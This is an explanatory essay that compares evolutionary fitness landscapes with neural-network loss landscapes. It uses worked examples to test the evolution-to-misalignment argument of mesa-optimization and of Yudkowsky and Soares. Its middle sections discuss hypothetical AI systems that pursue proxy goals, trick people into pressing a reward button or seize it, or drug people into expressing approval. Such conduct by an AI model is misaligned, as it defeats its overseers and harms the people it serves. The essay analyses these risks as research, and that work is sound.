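# Fitness landscapes and loss landscapes: does the comparison support arguments from evolution to AI misalignment?

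## What are a fitness landscape and a loss landscape?

A fitness landscape assigns each possible genotype of an organism a fitness, meaning its expected reproductive success in a given environment. A loss landscape assigns each possible setting of a neural network's weights a loss, meaning its error on the training data. Evolutionary biologists have pictured natural selection as climbing a fitness landscape since the 1930s, and machine-learning researchers picture training as descending a loss landscape.

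The similarity between the two landscapes matters outside biology and machine learning because of a well-known argument about AI. According to this argument, evolution selected humans for reproduction but produced creatures who mostly do not aim at it, and training may likewise produce AI systems that do not aim at what their developers trained them for. The strength of that inference depends partly on whether the two landscapes are alike in the relevant respects. Both have exact mathematical definitions, which differ in ways that the shared word "landscape" makes easy to miss.

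### Genotypes and their fitness

A genotype is the hereditary information that a parent passes to its offspring. Theorists write it as a string with a fixed number of sites. Depending on the problem, a site can be one letter of DNA, with four possible symbols, or a whole gene, with one symbol for each version, or allele, of that gene. In most of this theory, a mutation changes the symbol at one site. The Hamming distance between two genotypes is the number of sites at which they differ, so a mutation produces a genotype at distance one, called a neighbour. With n sites and k possible symbols at each site, there are kⁿ genotypes, and each has n(k − 1) neighbours.

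Height in a fitness landscape represents fitness. Pahujani and Krug (2025), in *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes*, measure fitness as the mean number of offspring and define a fitness landscape as a function that assigns this number to every genotype string. A peak is a genotype fitter than all its neighbours, the genotypes one mutation away, so it may not be the fittest genotype overall.

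In the simplest landscape, each mutation adds or subtracts a fixed amount of fitness, whatever else the genotype contains. Such a landscape has exactly one peak, and adding the beneficial mutations in any order leads up to it. In real organisms, a mutation's effect often depends on which other mutations are present, which is called epistasis.

Two genes with two alleles each are enough to see what epistasis can do. Write 0 for the original allele and 1 for the mutant, and give the four genotypes these invented fitness values:

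| Genotype | Fitness | Neighbours | Peak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 (original) | 1.0 | 10 and 01 | yes |
| 10 | 0.9 | 00 and 11 | no |
| 01 | 0.8 | 00 and 11 | no |
| 11 (double mutant) | 1.2 | 10 and 01 | yes |

One can imagine a gene for a lock and a gene for its key, where changing either alone spoils the fit but changing both gives a slightly better pair.

If the two mutations simply added up, the double mutant would have a fitness of 1.0 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. It has 1.2, so epistasis accounts for the other 0.5. The mutation at the second gene lowers fitness by 0.2 when the first gene is unmutated, but raises it by 0.3 (from 0.9 to 1.2) once the first gene has mutated. Likewise, the mutation at the first gene lowers fitness by 0.1 on its own but raises it by 0.4 once the second gene has mutated. Biologists call this change of sign sign epistasis, and they call it reciprocal when each mutation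 reverses the effect of the other, as here. The change of sign matters more here than the amount of epistasis because it gives the landscape two peaks, 00 and 11. Both of the two-step routes from 00 to 11 begin with a drop in fitness.

A one-sided reversal would not produce two peaks. If the fitness of 10 were 1.1 instead of 0.9, the second mutation would still be harmful alone and helpful after the first, but the first would help in either case. A path would then lead uphill from 00 through 10 to 11, the only peak. In their theory review *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026) credit Poelwijk and colleagues with the general proof that any landscape with several peaks must contain reciprocal sign epistasis, provided that no mutation leaves fitness unchanged. With more than two genes, a landscape can contain reciprocal sign epistasis and still have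 only one peak, because a mutation at a third gene may lead uphill from what looked like a second peak.

### Wright's picture and its two readings

The American geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the landscape picture in 1932, in a paper for the Sixth International Congress of Genetics. *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes* (Pigliucci, 2008) reports that Wright drew pictures because his mentor Edward East, who had organised the congress, feared that biologists would miss the point of the mathematics without them.

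Some of his drawings are networks that join each combination of alleles to the combinations one replacement away, for two, three, four and five genes. The largest has 32 combinations, each with five neighbours and ten further combinations two replacements away. This is the space of strings with Hamming distances, though he does not call it that.

Sewall Wright's famous drawing of a fitness landscape is a contour map with plus signs on the peaks, minus signs in the valleys and no labels on the axes. Wright knew that two dimensions could not represent the space he had in mind. He assumed about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible gene combinations, the number given by a thousand genes with ten alleles each. In such a space, every genotype has 9,000 neighbours that differ from it in one gene. Skipper and Dietrich (2012), in *Sewall Wright's Adaptive Landscape*, report that he estimated there were 10⁸⁰⁰ peaks. The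 statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher doubted that a space with so many dimensions would have many stable peaks.

Wright gave two accounts of what a point on this map represents. On the genotype reading, a point is one combination of genes, and its height is the fitness of that combination. On the population reading, a point is a whole population, placed according to how common each allele is within it, and its height is the average fitness of its members. Wright described the population reading in a February 1931 letter to Fisher, quoted in *A Shifting Terrain* (Dietrich and Skipper 2012). In 1988, he explained the published drawing in terms of genotypes packed side by side, each surrounded by those that differ from it in one gene.

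William Provine, Wright's biographer, thought the confusion invalidated the diagram. He argued that the genotype reading cannot produce the smooth surface in the drawing, because there is nothing between one genotype and the next, and that individual genotypes cannot be plotted on a surface whose points are populations. Wright answered that Provine had mistaken a metaphor for a mathematical model. Skipper and Dietrich agree with Wright that the diagram is useful, but grant that his own version of it was flawed. Provine's objection seems right about the drawing, but it does not undermine either reading on its own. The genotype reading requires only a function that assigns a fitness to each genotype string, not a smooth surface.

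Wright himself made the population reading precise in a lecture of 1941, which appeared as *Statistical Genetics and Evolution* (1942). There the mean fitness of possible populations, W̄, forms a surface over the allele frequencies, and the slope of the surface determines which way selection pushes the population. For an allele with frequency q, in a randomly mating population whose members carry two copies of each gene, the change per generation is

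Δq = [q(1 − q) / 2W̄] × ∂W̄/∂q,

where the last factor is the slope of mean fitness as the allele becomes more common. Wright warned that the formula holds only under the conditions of its derivation. One of them is that the relative fitness of each genotype stays constant, however common the genotype becomes.

The two-gene example has a surface of this kind too. Let p and q be the shares of the population that carry the mutant allele at the first and the second gene, and suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that each organism has one copy of each gene and that alleles combine at random. Mean fitness is then

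W̄ = 1 − 0.1p − 0.2q + 0.5pq.

Each corner of the square represents a population in which every member has the same one of the four genotypes, and the points inside represent mixtures. Mean fitness varies smoothly across the inside, and the corners 00 and 11 are still the high points. Between them, at p = 0.4 and q = 0.2, the surface is level at a height of 0.96. This point represents a mixed population, not the genotype of any organism. Like the ground around a mountain pass, the surface rises from there towards 00 and 11 and falls towards 10 and 01.

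The meaning of "fitness landscape" has never quite settled. Pigliucci notes in *Landscapes, Surfaces, and Morphospaces* that most of the literature after Wright worked with gene frequencies. Srivastava and colleagues, like Pahujani and Krug, define the landscape over genotypes, which is also the version that laboratories can measure piece by piece.

### Weights and their loss

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) describes how it is built from neurons. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant and applies a fixed function to the total. The outputs of some neurons serve as inputs to others. Once an engineer has chosen the design, the network's behaviour depends only on the weights, counting the added constants as weights too. If the network has d weights, each possible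 setting of them is a point in a d-dimensional space.

In the simplest case, the training data are pairs of an input and its desired output. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, for instance by averaging the squared differences over all the pairs. When the data and the network's design are fixed, the loss is a function of the weights only, called the loss landscape. A minimum is a setting of the weights from which no small change lowers the loss.

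Weights can change by arbitrarily small amounts, so a loss landscape normally has a slope for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. The gradient is the list of these slopes. Gradient descent subtracts from every weight a small multiple of its slope, computes the gradient again at the new point, and repeats. Computing the exact gradient requires a pass through all the data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) avoids most of that computation by estimating the gradient from a small random batch of data at each step.

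*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) distinguishes the loss on individual samples from the "population loss", which is the average error over all possible inputs (the term has nothing to do with biological populations). The population loss is a theoretical quantity, because a trainer has only finitely many examples of the target. Under standard approximations, SGD still amounts to a noisy descent on the population loss.

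A zero gradient is not enough to identify a minimum, because the slope is zero at the bottom of a bowl but also on a hilltop and in the middle of a mountain pass. Telling these apart requires the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues measure how the surface curves along a set of perpendicular directions. If the gradient is zero and all the eigenvalues are positive, the surface curves upwards in every direction and the point is a minimum. If some eigenvalues are positive and others negative, it is a saddle point, where some directions lead up and others down.

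### A loss landscape with two weights

Take a network that multiplies its input by a weight a and then multiplies the result by a second weight b. Train it to return 1 when the input is 1. Its output is ab, so the squared error is

L(a, b) = (ab − 1)².

The slope with respect to a is 2b(ab − 1), and the slope with respect to b is 2a(ab − 1). Each weight's slope is thus proportional to the other weight. *The Thalweg and the Loss Landscape of Deep Linear Networks without Hessians* (2026) uses this feature to trace the paths of gradient descent in the same network. At a = b = 0.5, the loss is 0.5625 and both slopes are −0.75, so a gradient step with a multiplier of 0.1 raises both weights to 0.575 and lowers the loss to about 0.448.

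Both slopes are zero at (0, 0), where the loss is 1. The Hessian there has zeros on its diagonal and −2 in the other two places, so its eigenvalues are +2 and −2, and the origin is a saddle point. The loss falls to 0.9801 if a and b both move to 0.1, but rises to 1.0201 if they move to 0.1 and −0.1. Changing only one weight leaves the loss at 1, because the product of the two stays at zero.

The slopes are also zero wherever ab = 1, and so is the loss. These points form a hyperbola with two branches. *The Landscape of Multi-Layer Linear Neural Network* (2021), which analyzes the same function, identifies this curve as the full set of global minima and the origin as the only saddle. At any point on the curve, one eigenvalue of the Hessian is zero, since a step along the curve leaves the loss unchanged, and the other is 2(a² + b²). The sides of the valley are gentle at (1, 1), where the second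 eigenvalue is 4, and steep at (10, 0.1), where it is about 200. The network computes the same function at both points because its output depends only on the product ab. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates* (2024) proves that, more generally, the global minima of linear networks, which only multiply and add, form a smooth surface on which the Hessian has one zero eigenvalue per dimension of the surface and no negative ones.

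Zero eigenvalues can also make the Hessian uninformative. With a third weight, the loss becomes (abc − 1)², and every second derivative is zero at the origin. The origin is still a saddle, because the loss falls when all three weights increase together and rises when they all decrease together. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) calls a saddle strict if its Hessian has at least one positive and one negative eigenvalue, as in the two-weight example. The three-weight saddle is non-strict. According to *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, plateaus often surround non-strict saddles, and training may slow badly there.

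### How the two objects differ

Selection climbs and training descends only by convention, since putting a minus sign in front of the loss turns its minima into peaks. In 1895, long before Wright, the French engineer Armand Janet drew diagrams in which selection pulls a species down into a valley, as gravity would. Dietrich and Skipper reproduce these diagrams.

Genotypes are discrete, while a network's weights vary continuously, and this leads to further differences. A genotype has a finite list of neighbours, so comparing its fitness with theirs shows whether it is a peak. It has no gradient or Hessian. The closest equivalent to a saddle point is a genotype with some fitter and some less fit neighbours, but that describes almost any genotype partway up a slope. In the two-gene example, moving directly from 00 to 11 would increase fitness, but it requires two mutations at once. A gradient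 step adjusts all the weights together, so near the saddle of (ab − 1)² it can move along the diagonal that lowers the loss. The definitions of "peak" and "minimum" also differ, because a peak must be fitter than all its neighbours, while a minimum can have the same loss as nearby points, as every point on the curve ab = 1 does.

An ordinary training run has one weight setting at any moment, so it occupies a single point on the loss landscape. A population usually contains many genotypes at once, so it occupies many points on a fitness landscape. Theorists often reduce these to one point by assuming strong selection and weak mutation. Beneficial mutations are then so rare that one spreads through the whole population before the next arrives. As Parks, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes*, the population then moves from genotype to neighbouring genotype.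 The assumption suits some populations much better than others.

Researchers have measured only small parts of any real fitness landscape. Parks and colleagues distinguish landscapes for which experimenters have measured every combination of a chosen set of mutations, landscapes with only some combinations measured, and landscapes reconstructed from incomplete observations. The complete ones are small. Pahujani and Krug mention a study of nine DNA letters in one gene of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Nine letters have 4⁹ = 262,144 possible sequences, and the bacterium's whole genome has millions of letters. Researchers also often measure a stand-in for fitness. In another study Pahujani and Krug describe, researchers took the 15 mutations that separate the spike protein of the original Wuhan coronavirus from that of the Omicron BA.1 variant and measured how tightly the protein binds to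 human cells. Those researchers thought Omicron had spread by escaping immunity, which would make binding the wrong stand-in.

A loss landscape is also far too large to tabulate, but anyone with the network and its training data can compute the loss and its gradient at any point. This includes points that no training run would reach, such as those on a straight line between two trained networks.

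## What does the evolution argument claim, and which of its steps depend on the landscape?

In the evolution argument, selection rewarded inclusive genetic fitness, meaning an organism's success in passing on copies of its genes, including the copies that relatives carry. People instead want food, sex, company and comfort, which usually went along with fitness in the past. The worry is that an AI system may likewise pursue something that merely accompanied a low loss during training.

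### The main versions

Much of the vocabulary comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible plans or actions for those that score well by a criterion represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it is not an optimizer, because the searching was done by its designer. Training is an optimizer, since it searches through weight settings. If the resulting network also searches, through possible actions, there are two optimizers with two criteria. The base objective is the loss or reward that the trainers chose, and the mesa-objective is the criterion by which the network picks its actions. In symbols,

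θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

Here θ stands for the weights and π for a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. The mesa-objective affects the training score only through the policy it leads to, so any two mesa-objectives that produce the same behaviour in training get the same score. In the evolution example, selection is the base optimizer, and human brains are optimizers it produced. A person's decision not to have children can serve their own aims very well but score badly on genetic fitness.

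Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put the argument more forcefully in 2022. In *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, he argues that training hard on an exact loss function does not give the AI that function as its goal. He argues that a limited search finds solutions in a certain order, and that the first ones to behave well do not have the matching goal inside. His evidence is humans, the only known case in which an outer search produced general intelligence.

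In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares also uses contraception to argue that understanding what the search rewarded does not make a creature adopt it as a goal. Our ape ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and they could not have reasoned about genetic fitness. Modern humans can, but they did not start eating and having sex for the sake of fitness. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food.

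Yudkowsky and Soares repeated the argument for a general audience in chapter 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) recounts their sugar example. Prehistoric people survived more often if they sought out energy-rich food. Selection favoured those who enjoyed the taste of sugar, without giving them a desire for energy as such, and their descendants went on to make sucralose, which tastes sweet but has no nutritional value. Similarly, an AI trained to win people's approval might discover, once it had more power, that it could drug them into expressing happiness.

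Sucralose, like contraception, lets people satisfy a drive without getting what made the drive useful. The book also uses sucralose, along with ice cream and the peacock's tail, to argue that knowing how a mind evolved or was trained reveals little about what it will want in other conditions. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review written on the day of publication, treats this claim as central to the book's case.

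### Goals and sudden gains in ability

The evolution argument often combines two claims. One is that a search can produce a system whose goals differ from what the search rewarded. The other is that ability will at some point spread quickly to new domains while good behaviour fails to keep up, which Soares calls the "sharp left turn". His evidence is that humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. Yudkowsky adds that, by his count, about 40,000 of the 50,000 years of the modern human take-off had passed before farming, and that contraception arrived later still, when technology was changing too fast for selection to respond.

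Both men explain the difference between ability and goals in much the same way. A creature with false beliefs makes bad predictions and suffers for it, so many kinds of training push towards the same accurate ways of thinking. Nothing comparable corrects a goal that works well in training and badly elsewhere. Soares compares general ability to an "attractor well" in which the system's goal is a free parameter. He does not define the well over weights, though the phrase sounds like a feature of a loss landscape, and no measurement of a landscape would directly confirm it.

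Either claim could hold without the other. If a system had the wrong goal but its abilities grew slowly, its developers would have time to notice. A sudden gain in ability would be much less alarming if the system had the right goal. Pope attributes the human spurt to people passing knowledge to their successors, and he thinks AI training has already made that gain. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, also presents the opposite case, that good behaviour generalises further than ability, and traces part of the disagreement to how much supervision each side assumes. The shape of a landscape matters mainly for the claim about goals.

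### The claim about goals in four steps

The claim presupposes that training produces something with goals in the first place. Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of when it would. Suppose that training can supply P bits of optimization, where one bit halves the set of remaining possibilities, and that the environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Building a network that does x bits of searching for itself costs f(x), and training divides what is left among the situations. Each situation then gets

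(P − f(x))/N + x.

If each bit of inner search takes 50 bits to build, inner search does better than fixed habits once there are more than 50 kinds of situation. With P = 1,000 bits in total and ten situations, fixed habits get 100 bits per situation, while inner search gets only 20. With a hundred situations, fixed habits get 10 bits each and inner search still gets 20. In biology, plants correspond to fixed habits and animals with nervous systems to inner search. The model's assumptions are questionable, as its authors acknowledge, and it does not specify what goal the inner search would have.

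From there, the argument needs some account of how the wrong goal gets in. Its main versions contain four steps, though no author sets them out in this form:

1. Local search stops at whatever solution it reaches first.
2. Many solutions score equally well in training but behave differently outside it.
3. The search has preferences among these solutions, and they are not the designer's.
4. Chance and history decide which solution the search finds, and changing it afterwards is hard.

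All four say something about a landscape, but none is only about a landscape.

| Step | What depends on the landscape | What depends on something else |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stopping early | how common peaks or minima are, and how good | how far the search can jump |
| 2. Many equal solutions | how many points share the best score | what those solutions do in new conditions |
| 3. Preferences | whether some solutions are easier to reach | how the search moves, and what the designer wanted |
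| 4. Chance and history | whether barriers separate the solutions | where the search starts, and who can intervene later |

An example from Hubinger and colleagues makes the steps concrete. They imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. Its reward is for reaching doors, but an agent that seeks red things would earn just as much. Reduce this to a network with two weights that scores objects. It multiplies one input, which is 1 for a door and 0 otherwise, by a weight u. It multiplies a second input, which is 3 for a red object and 0 otherwise, by a weight v, and adds the results. The score should be 1 for a door and 0 for anything else. If the training data contain only red doors, the loss is

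L(u, v) = (u + 3v − 1)²,

which is zero everywhere on the line u + 3v = 1.

If gradient descent starts at u = v = 0, the slope for v is always three times the slope for u, so the weights move in that proportion and, with small steps, come to rest at u = 0.1 and v = 0.3. The slope is zero there, so nothing pushes the network along the line to another solution. The search does stop at the first solution it reaches, but it isn't stuck at a bad one. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a local search may never find an excellent solution if poor ones surround it, as less fit neighbours surround the double mutant in the two-gene example. Yudkowsky and Soares give squirrels as an example in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement. They argue that selection could stumble on an instinct for hoarding nuts far more easily than on a squirrel that plans for the sake of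 its genes, and that squirrels had to survive winters in the meantime.

If both kinds of search regularly ended at solutions much worse than others nearby, that would support the step. Gradual paths from early solutions to better ones would count against it, provided the search took them. Hubinger and colleagues themselves think a system might learn to pursue proxies first and the real objective later, because the real objective requires everything the proxies require and more.

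The line of zero loss contains very different networks. With u = 1 and v = 0, the network recognises doors and gives a blue door a score of 1. With u = 0 and v = 1/3, it recognises redness and gives a blue door a score of 0. On the curve ab = 1 from the earlier example, however, every point computes the same function. Because a landscape can have infinitely many equally good solutions that all behave the same way, researchers cannot establish the second step by counting solutions and have to test them in new conditions.

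Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Thou Art Godshatter* similarly argues that an organism that valued only reproduction would not need a separate drive to eat, because it would know that starving prevents reproduction. In ancestral conditions it might have behaved much like a creature with ordinary appetites, but it would never have invented condoms or cookies. Sotala objects that selection had no single fixed target, since it favoured different traits at different times. A reader replying to *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* answers that choosing another target would not have helped, because selection always favours everything locally equivalent to its target.

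More varied data shrink the set of equivalent solutions, but Hubinger and colleagues describe a case where the data show which goal is rewarded and training still cannot select for it. Pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward arrives with the light, so the timing shows that the reward is for the light and not the press. But an agent that wants to press buttons and an agent that wants the lamp lit behave identically, and training selects only on behavior. Finding networks with equal losses that competently pursue different goals in new conditions would support the second step. If networks with equal losses nearly always pursued the same goal in new conditions, the evolution argument would be much weaker.

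In the two-weight network, descent from zero put more weight on redness than on doors. The trained network gives a blue door a score of 0.1 and a red object that is not a door 0.9. The programmer expressed no preference for redness, but it is the stronger signal, so a small change in its weight reduces the loss more than an equal change in the door weight.

Human evolution may have favored goals that take little information to specify and little computation to act on. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain can avoid stubbing its toe without that calculation. Early humans could not infer the existence of DNA from what they saw and heard, so a desire to spread it would have required an inborn model of DNA, which would have taken a lot of genetic information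 to encode. Yudkowsky makes the broader claim in *AGI Ruin* that being intelligent has a simple core, while having the right goals does not.

A preference for simple solutions can also work in the designer's favour. *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between a pessimist named Doomimir and an optimist named Simplicia, gives the example of programs that do modular arithmetic. Countless programs are correct on inputs up to a googol (10¹⁰⁰) and go wrong above it, but even Doomimir expects the shortest program that works up to a googol to work above it too. So measuring a bias towards simplicity would not be enough to settle the third step, which also depends on whether the simple solution is the intended one in cases where the two could differ.

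Chance and history can also affect the same network. If it starts at u = 0.5 and v = 0, it stops at u = 0.55 and v = 0.15 and gives a blue door 0.55 instead of 0.1, so its behaviour depends on where it started. But the change is easy to undo. Adding one blue door to the training data, with the correct score of 1, leaves u = 1 and v = 0 as the only setting with zero loss, and further descent leads straight there. For the full step to hold in real networks, runs from different starts would have to reach different goals, and those goals would have to survive later training. It would be evidence against the step if runs converged on the same goals, or if a little retraining changed the goals thoroughly.

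Yudkowsky and Soares rely a good deal on history for the biological side of the argument. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, they suggest that empathy arose because our ancestors predicted other apes by using their own brains as templates, and this process was not fully separate from their own feelings. They also point to cultural accidents, such as Christian universalism's role in ending most slavery. They offer the account of empathy as a guess and say the real story is probably more complicated, and no experiment has shown how often kindness would appear if primate evolution were repeated.

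### Which steps the argument can do without

The argument needs the second step most. If all solutions with the best training score behaved the same way in every situation, it would not matter which one the search found. A search that got stuck at a poor solution could still produce the wrong goal, but trainers would see from the high loss that something was wrong.

The argument does not require local search. Simplicia, the optimist in *The Standard Analogy*, would be terrified of a computer that could try every program and pick the simplest one that gets people to press a reward button most often. A capable program could trick them into pressing the button or seize it, and this failure does not depend on local peaks or minima because the computer tries every program.

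The argument also doesn't need both a bad preference and a large role for chance, since either can lead to a wrong solution among many equal ones. Evidence for one tends to be evidence against the other, because a search with a strong preference ends in much the same place on every run. Trainers can learn what a preference is, even a bad one, and choose their data accordingly, which is roughly Simplicia's proposal. If the result depends on chance, they can only test the solution they got.

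The difficulty of changing a wrong goal affects how dangerous the goal is but doesn't explain how it arose. The claim about sudden gains in ability matters here because Yudkowsky and Soares expect some faults to appear only once a system is too capable for anyone to correct safely. If they are right, the fact that the system was easy to retrain earlier would offer little reassurance.

Even if the two landscapes matched in every measurable respect, that would not be enough to extend the conclusion from humans to AI. The door-recogniser and the redness-recogniser sit at the same height on the same landscape, so height cannot distinguish them. Two searches can also move differently over the same surface. Pope doubts that a genome corresponds to a network's weights at all, and others reply that training resembles selective breeding, since trainers choose the conditions. A mismatch between the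 landscapes would not refute the conclusion either, because two quite different landscapes could each lead a search to the wrong goal for different reasons.

### Existence proof and forecast

How closely evolution must resemble training depends on what the argument uses evolution to prove. Hubinger and colleagues call it an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, and they do not expect the comparison to withstand close scrutiny. An existence proof needs only one case. If selection rewarded only fitness and produced creatures that plan capably towards other goals, then rewarding a quantity does not guarantee a system that pursues it. This would follow even if the two landscapes were entirely different.

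This argument is sound, but few people hold the view it refutes. When Doomimir claims to have refuted the idea that training on a reward always produces a pursuer of that reward, Simplicia calls the idea "really dumb". She objects instead to how he describes the human case. A farmer breeds cows for milk, and nobody insists that the farmer is "really" breeding them for fitness. By that standard, selection trained humans to mate, hunt, find allies and avoid disease, and humans do want most of those things. *Evolution Solved Alignment* makes a different objection, that human intelligence was an enormous success by evolution's measure. That seems a fair objection to using humans as an example of disaster, but it doesn't answer the narrower point that humans aim at something other than fitness.

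A forecast that the human outcome will happen again requires much more. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that he sees "deep theoretical reasons" to expect this, and he holds that the same dynamic applies to natural selection and gradient descent. He anticipates the reply that gradient descent has less of an information bottleneck, and warns against dismissing the one case in which a search produced general intelligence. The warning is reasonable, but we cannot tell from a single case which of its features caused the result. Hubinger and colleagues argue that humans value proxies for genetic fitness partly because DNA can carry only limited information and our ancestors knew nothing of genetics. They say machine learning differs from evolution in this respect. Soares also grants that people have a better chance than natural selection had, because they can foresee the problem and adjust how they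 train AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares base their forecast on differences between evolution and gradient descent as well as similarities. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of the online supplement, they stress that selection had to encode its results in about 750 megabytes of DNA. Genes that build a genuine friend were a simple way to make an organism look like a good friend, and selection favours simple solutions much more sharply than gradient descent does. Gradient descent has room for vast numbers of conversational patterns, so it can produce friendly behaviour without friendship. They therefore use the similarities between the two searches to predict that AI systems will miss their target, and the differences to predict that the systems will not end up kind in the way that some humans did. These predictions are consistent, but the same evidence could support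 one and weaken the other. If gradient descent favoured simple solutions as strongly as selection does, crude proxies would become more likely, and so might genuine friendliness.

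## Do these searches get stuck at local peaks and minima?

A search that only moves uphill stops at the first peak it reaches, even if a higher one lies elsewhere. In the two-gene example, a population at 00 cannot reach the fitter double mutant one mutation at a time, because both routes begin with a drop in fitness. How often real searches get stuck depends on the number and height of the peaks and on how many routes lead to the highest ones. Biologists were arguing about this in 1931, and machine-learning researchers began a similar argument about eighty years later.

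### Fisher's objection and Wright's model

Fisher raised the objection in a letter to Wright. As Pahujani and Krug restate his argument, a level point on a one-dimensional curve is a maximum if the curve bends downwards there. In n dimensions, the surface has to bend downwards in all n directions, so most level points should be saddles. If each direction were equally likely to bend up or down, independently of the others, a level point would be a peak with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is one in 1,024 for ten dimensions and less than one in 10³⁰ for a hundred.

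In his reply, which Plutynski quotes in *The Rise and Fall of the Adaptive Landscape?*, Wright accepted that more dimensions make it more likely that a continuously upward path joins one point to another. But he still believed there were vast numbers of peaks, and in 1935 he worked out a case in *Evolution in Populations in Approximate Equilibrium*.

In his model, a trait such as body size depends on n genes whose effects add up, and fitness falls with the square of the distance from the best size. The effects add up for size but not for fitness, since an allele that increases size helps a small animal and harms a large one. Measured from the best possible value, the mean fitness of a population is

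−V − (M − O)²,

where M is the average size, O is the best size and V is the genetic variance in size.

In a simple example, size depends on two genes. Each organism has two copies of each gene, and every "plus" allele adds one unit of size, so sizes run from 0 to 4. The best size is 2. If the plus alleles have frequencies q₁ and q₂, then the average size is M = 2q₁ + 2q₂ and the variance is V = 2q₁(1 − q₁) + 2q₂(1 − q₂). The score reaches its maximum of 0 when everyone has only plus alleles at one gene and none at the other. There are two such populations. Halfway between them, at q₁ = q₂ = 0.5, the average size is still 2 but individuals differ, so the score is −1. This halfway point is a saddle, because the score rises in some directions and falls in others. Moving to 0.6 and 0.4 keeps the average at 2 but reduces the variance to 0.96, which raises the score to −0.96. Moving both frequencies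 to 0.6 lowers the score to −1.12.

Every level point where two or more genes still vary is a saddle, because the same trade-off is available there. With ten genes of equal effect and the best size in the middle, the peaks are the 10!/(5!)² = 252 combinations with exactly five plus genes. Applying Wright's equilibrium formula to every possible set of varying genes gives 34,131 saddles, or about 135 for each peak. Even the lowest saddle is only 5 units below the peaks, compared with 100 units for the worst genotype.

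Fisher was right about the proportions, at least in this model. But a population does not stay at a saddle, since the slightest displacement in the right direction sends it uphill again. It ends on one of the 252 peaks however many saddles there are. Whether it is badly stuck there depends on how high the peaks are, which can't be worked out from the ratio of saddles to peaks. In this model all 252 are equally high, so the population loses nothing by ending on one rather than another. Wright thought that for whole organisms the peaks would be at all heights, because each gene affects many traits. He proposed that chance could carry small local populations across the shallow saddles. Later theory cast doubt on this idea. Plutynski reports that the expected wait for such a crossing grows exponentially with the size of the population times the depth of the valley.

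### The saddle argument in deep learning

In 2007, the physicists Alan Bray and David Dean found that on random smooth surfaces in many dimensions, level points high on the surface nearly always have many downward directions, while the minima are concentrated near the bottom. In 2014, Yann Dauphin and colleagues tested whether neural networks behave similarly. They trained small networks on shrunken images, located level points of the loss, and calculated what share of the Hessian's eigenvalues was negative at each. The share rose with the loss, meaning that high-loss points were saddles with many downward directions and that points with few downward directions had low loss.

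Coin tosses cannot produce that pattern, because their odds do not depend on the height of the surface. The signs of the curvatures are dependent for two reasons. One is that the curvatures are eigenvalues of a single matrix. If the entries of a symmetric two-by-two matrix are random numbers from a bell curve, with the off-diagonal entry given half the variance of the others, as is standard, the chance that both eigenvalues are positive is about 15%, not the 25% expected from two fair coin tosses. A large off-diagonal entry can make the surface curve downwards along a diagonal even when it curves upwards along both axes, just as two mutations can help together when each is harmful alone.

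The other reason involves the error. For the two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)², the Hessian is the sum of two parts:

| Part | Entries of the matrix (first row; second row) | Can it have a negative eigenvalue? |
|---|---|---|
| From the slopes of the output | 2b², 2ab; 2ab, 2a² | no |
| From the error | 0, 2(ab − 1); 2(ab − 1), 0 | yes, unless ab = 1 |

At the origin, the error is −1, the first part is zero, and the second part provides the downward direction. Along the curve ab = 1, the error is zero, so the second part disappears and no downward direction remains. The curvature of any squared-error loss splits this way. Only the second part can be negative, and it is multiplied by the errors, so small errors limit how sharply the loss can curve downward. This explains at least some of the correlation that Dauphin and colleagues measured.

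If the pattern holds for large networks, gradient descent can leave most of the level points it meets at a high loss, which counts against the idea that training stops at poor solutions. The theory behind this is still incomplete. Huang and Deng (2027) note in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* that the early arguments borrowed from the physics of disordered magnets, and that nobody has verified the borrowed assumptions, such as independence between variables, for practical networks. There is a proof that deep linear networks have no bad local minima under squared error, but it does not extend to cross-entropy, the loss commonly used to train classifiers and language models. Researchers do consistently find that trained networks have a few large Hessian eigenvalues and a great many close to zero, so training usually seems to end somewhere like a valley floor, almost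 level in most directions.

### Counting peaks on a random landscape

Genotypes have no curvature, so biologists need another way to do the count. A common starting point is to give every genotype a random fitness, unrelated to that of its neighbours. A genotype with L sites and a possible symbols at each is a peak if it is the fittest of a group consisting of itself and its (a − 1)L neighbours. Every member of the group is equally likely to be the fittest, so the probability is

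1 / [(a − 1)L + 1].

For nine letters of DNA, a = 4 and L = 9, so the probability is 1/28. We therefore expect about 9,362 peaks among the 262,144 genotypes.

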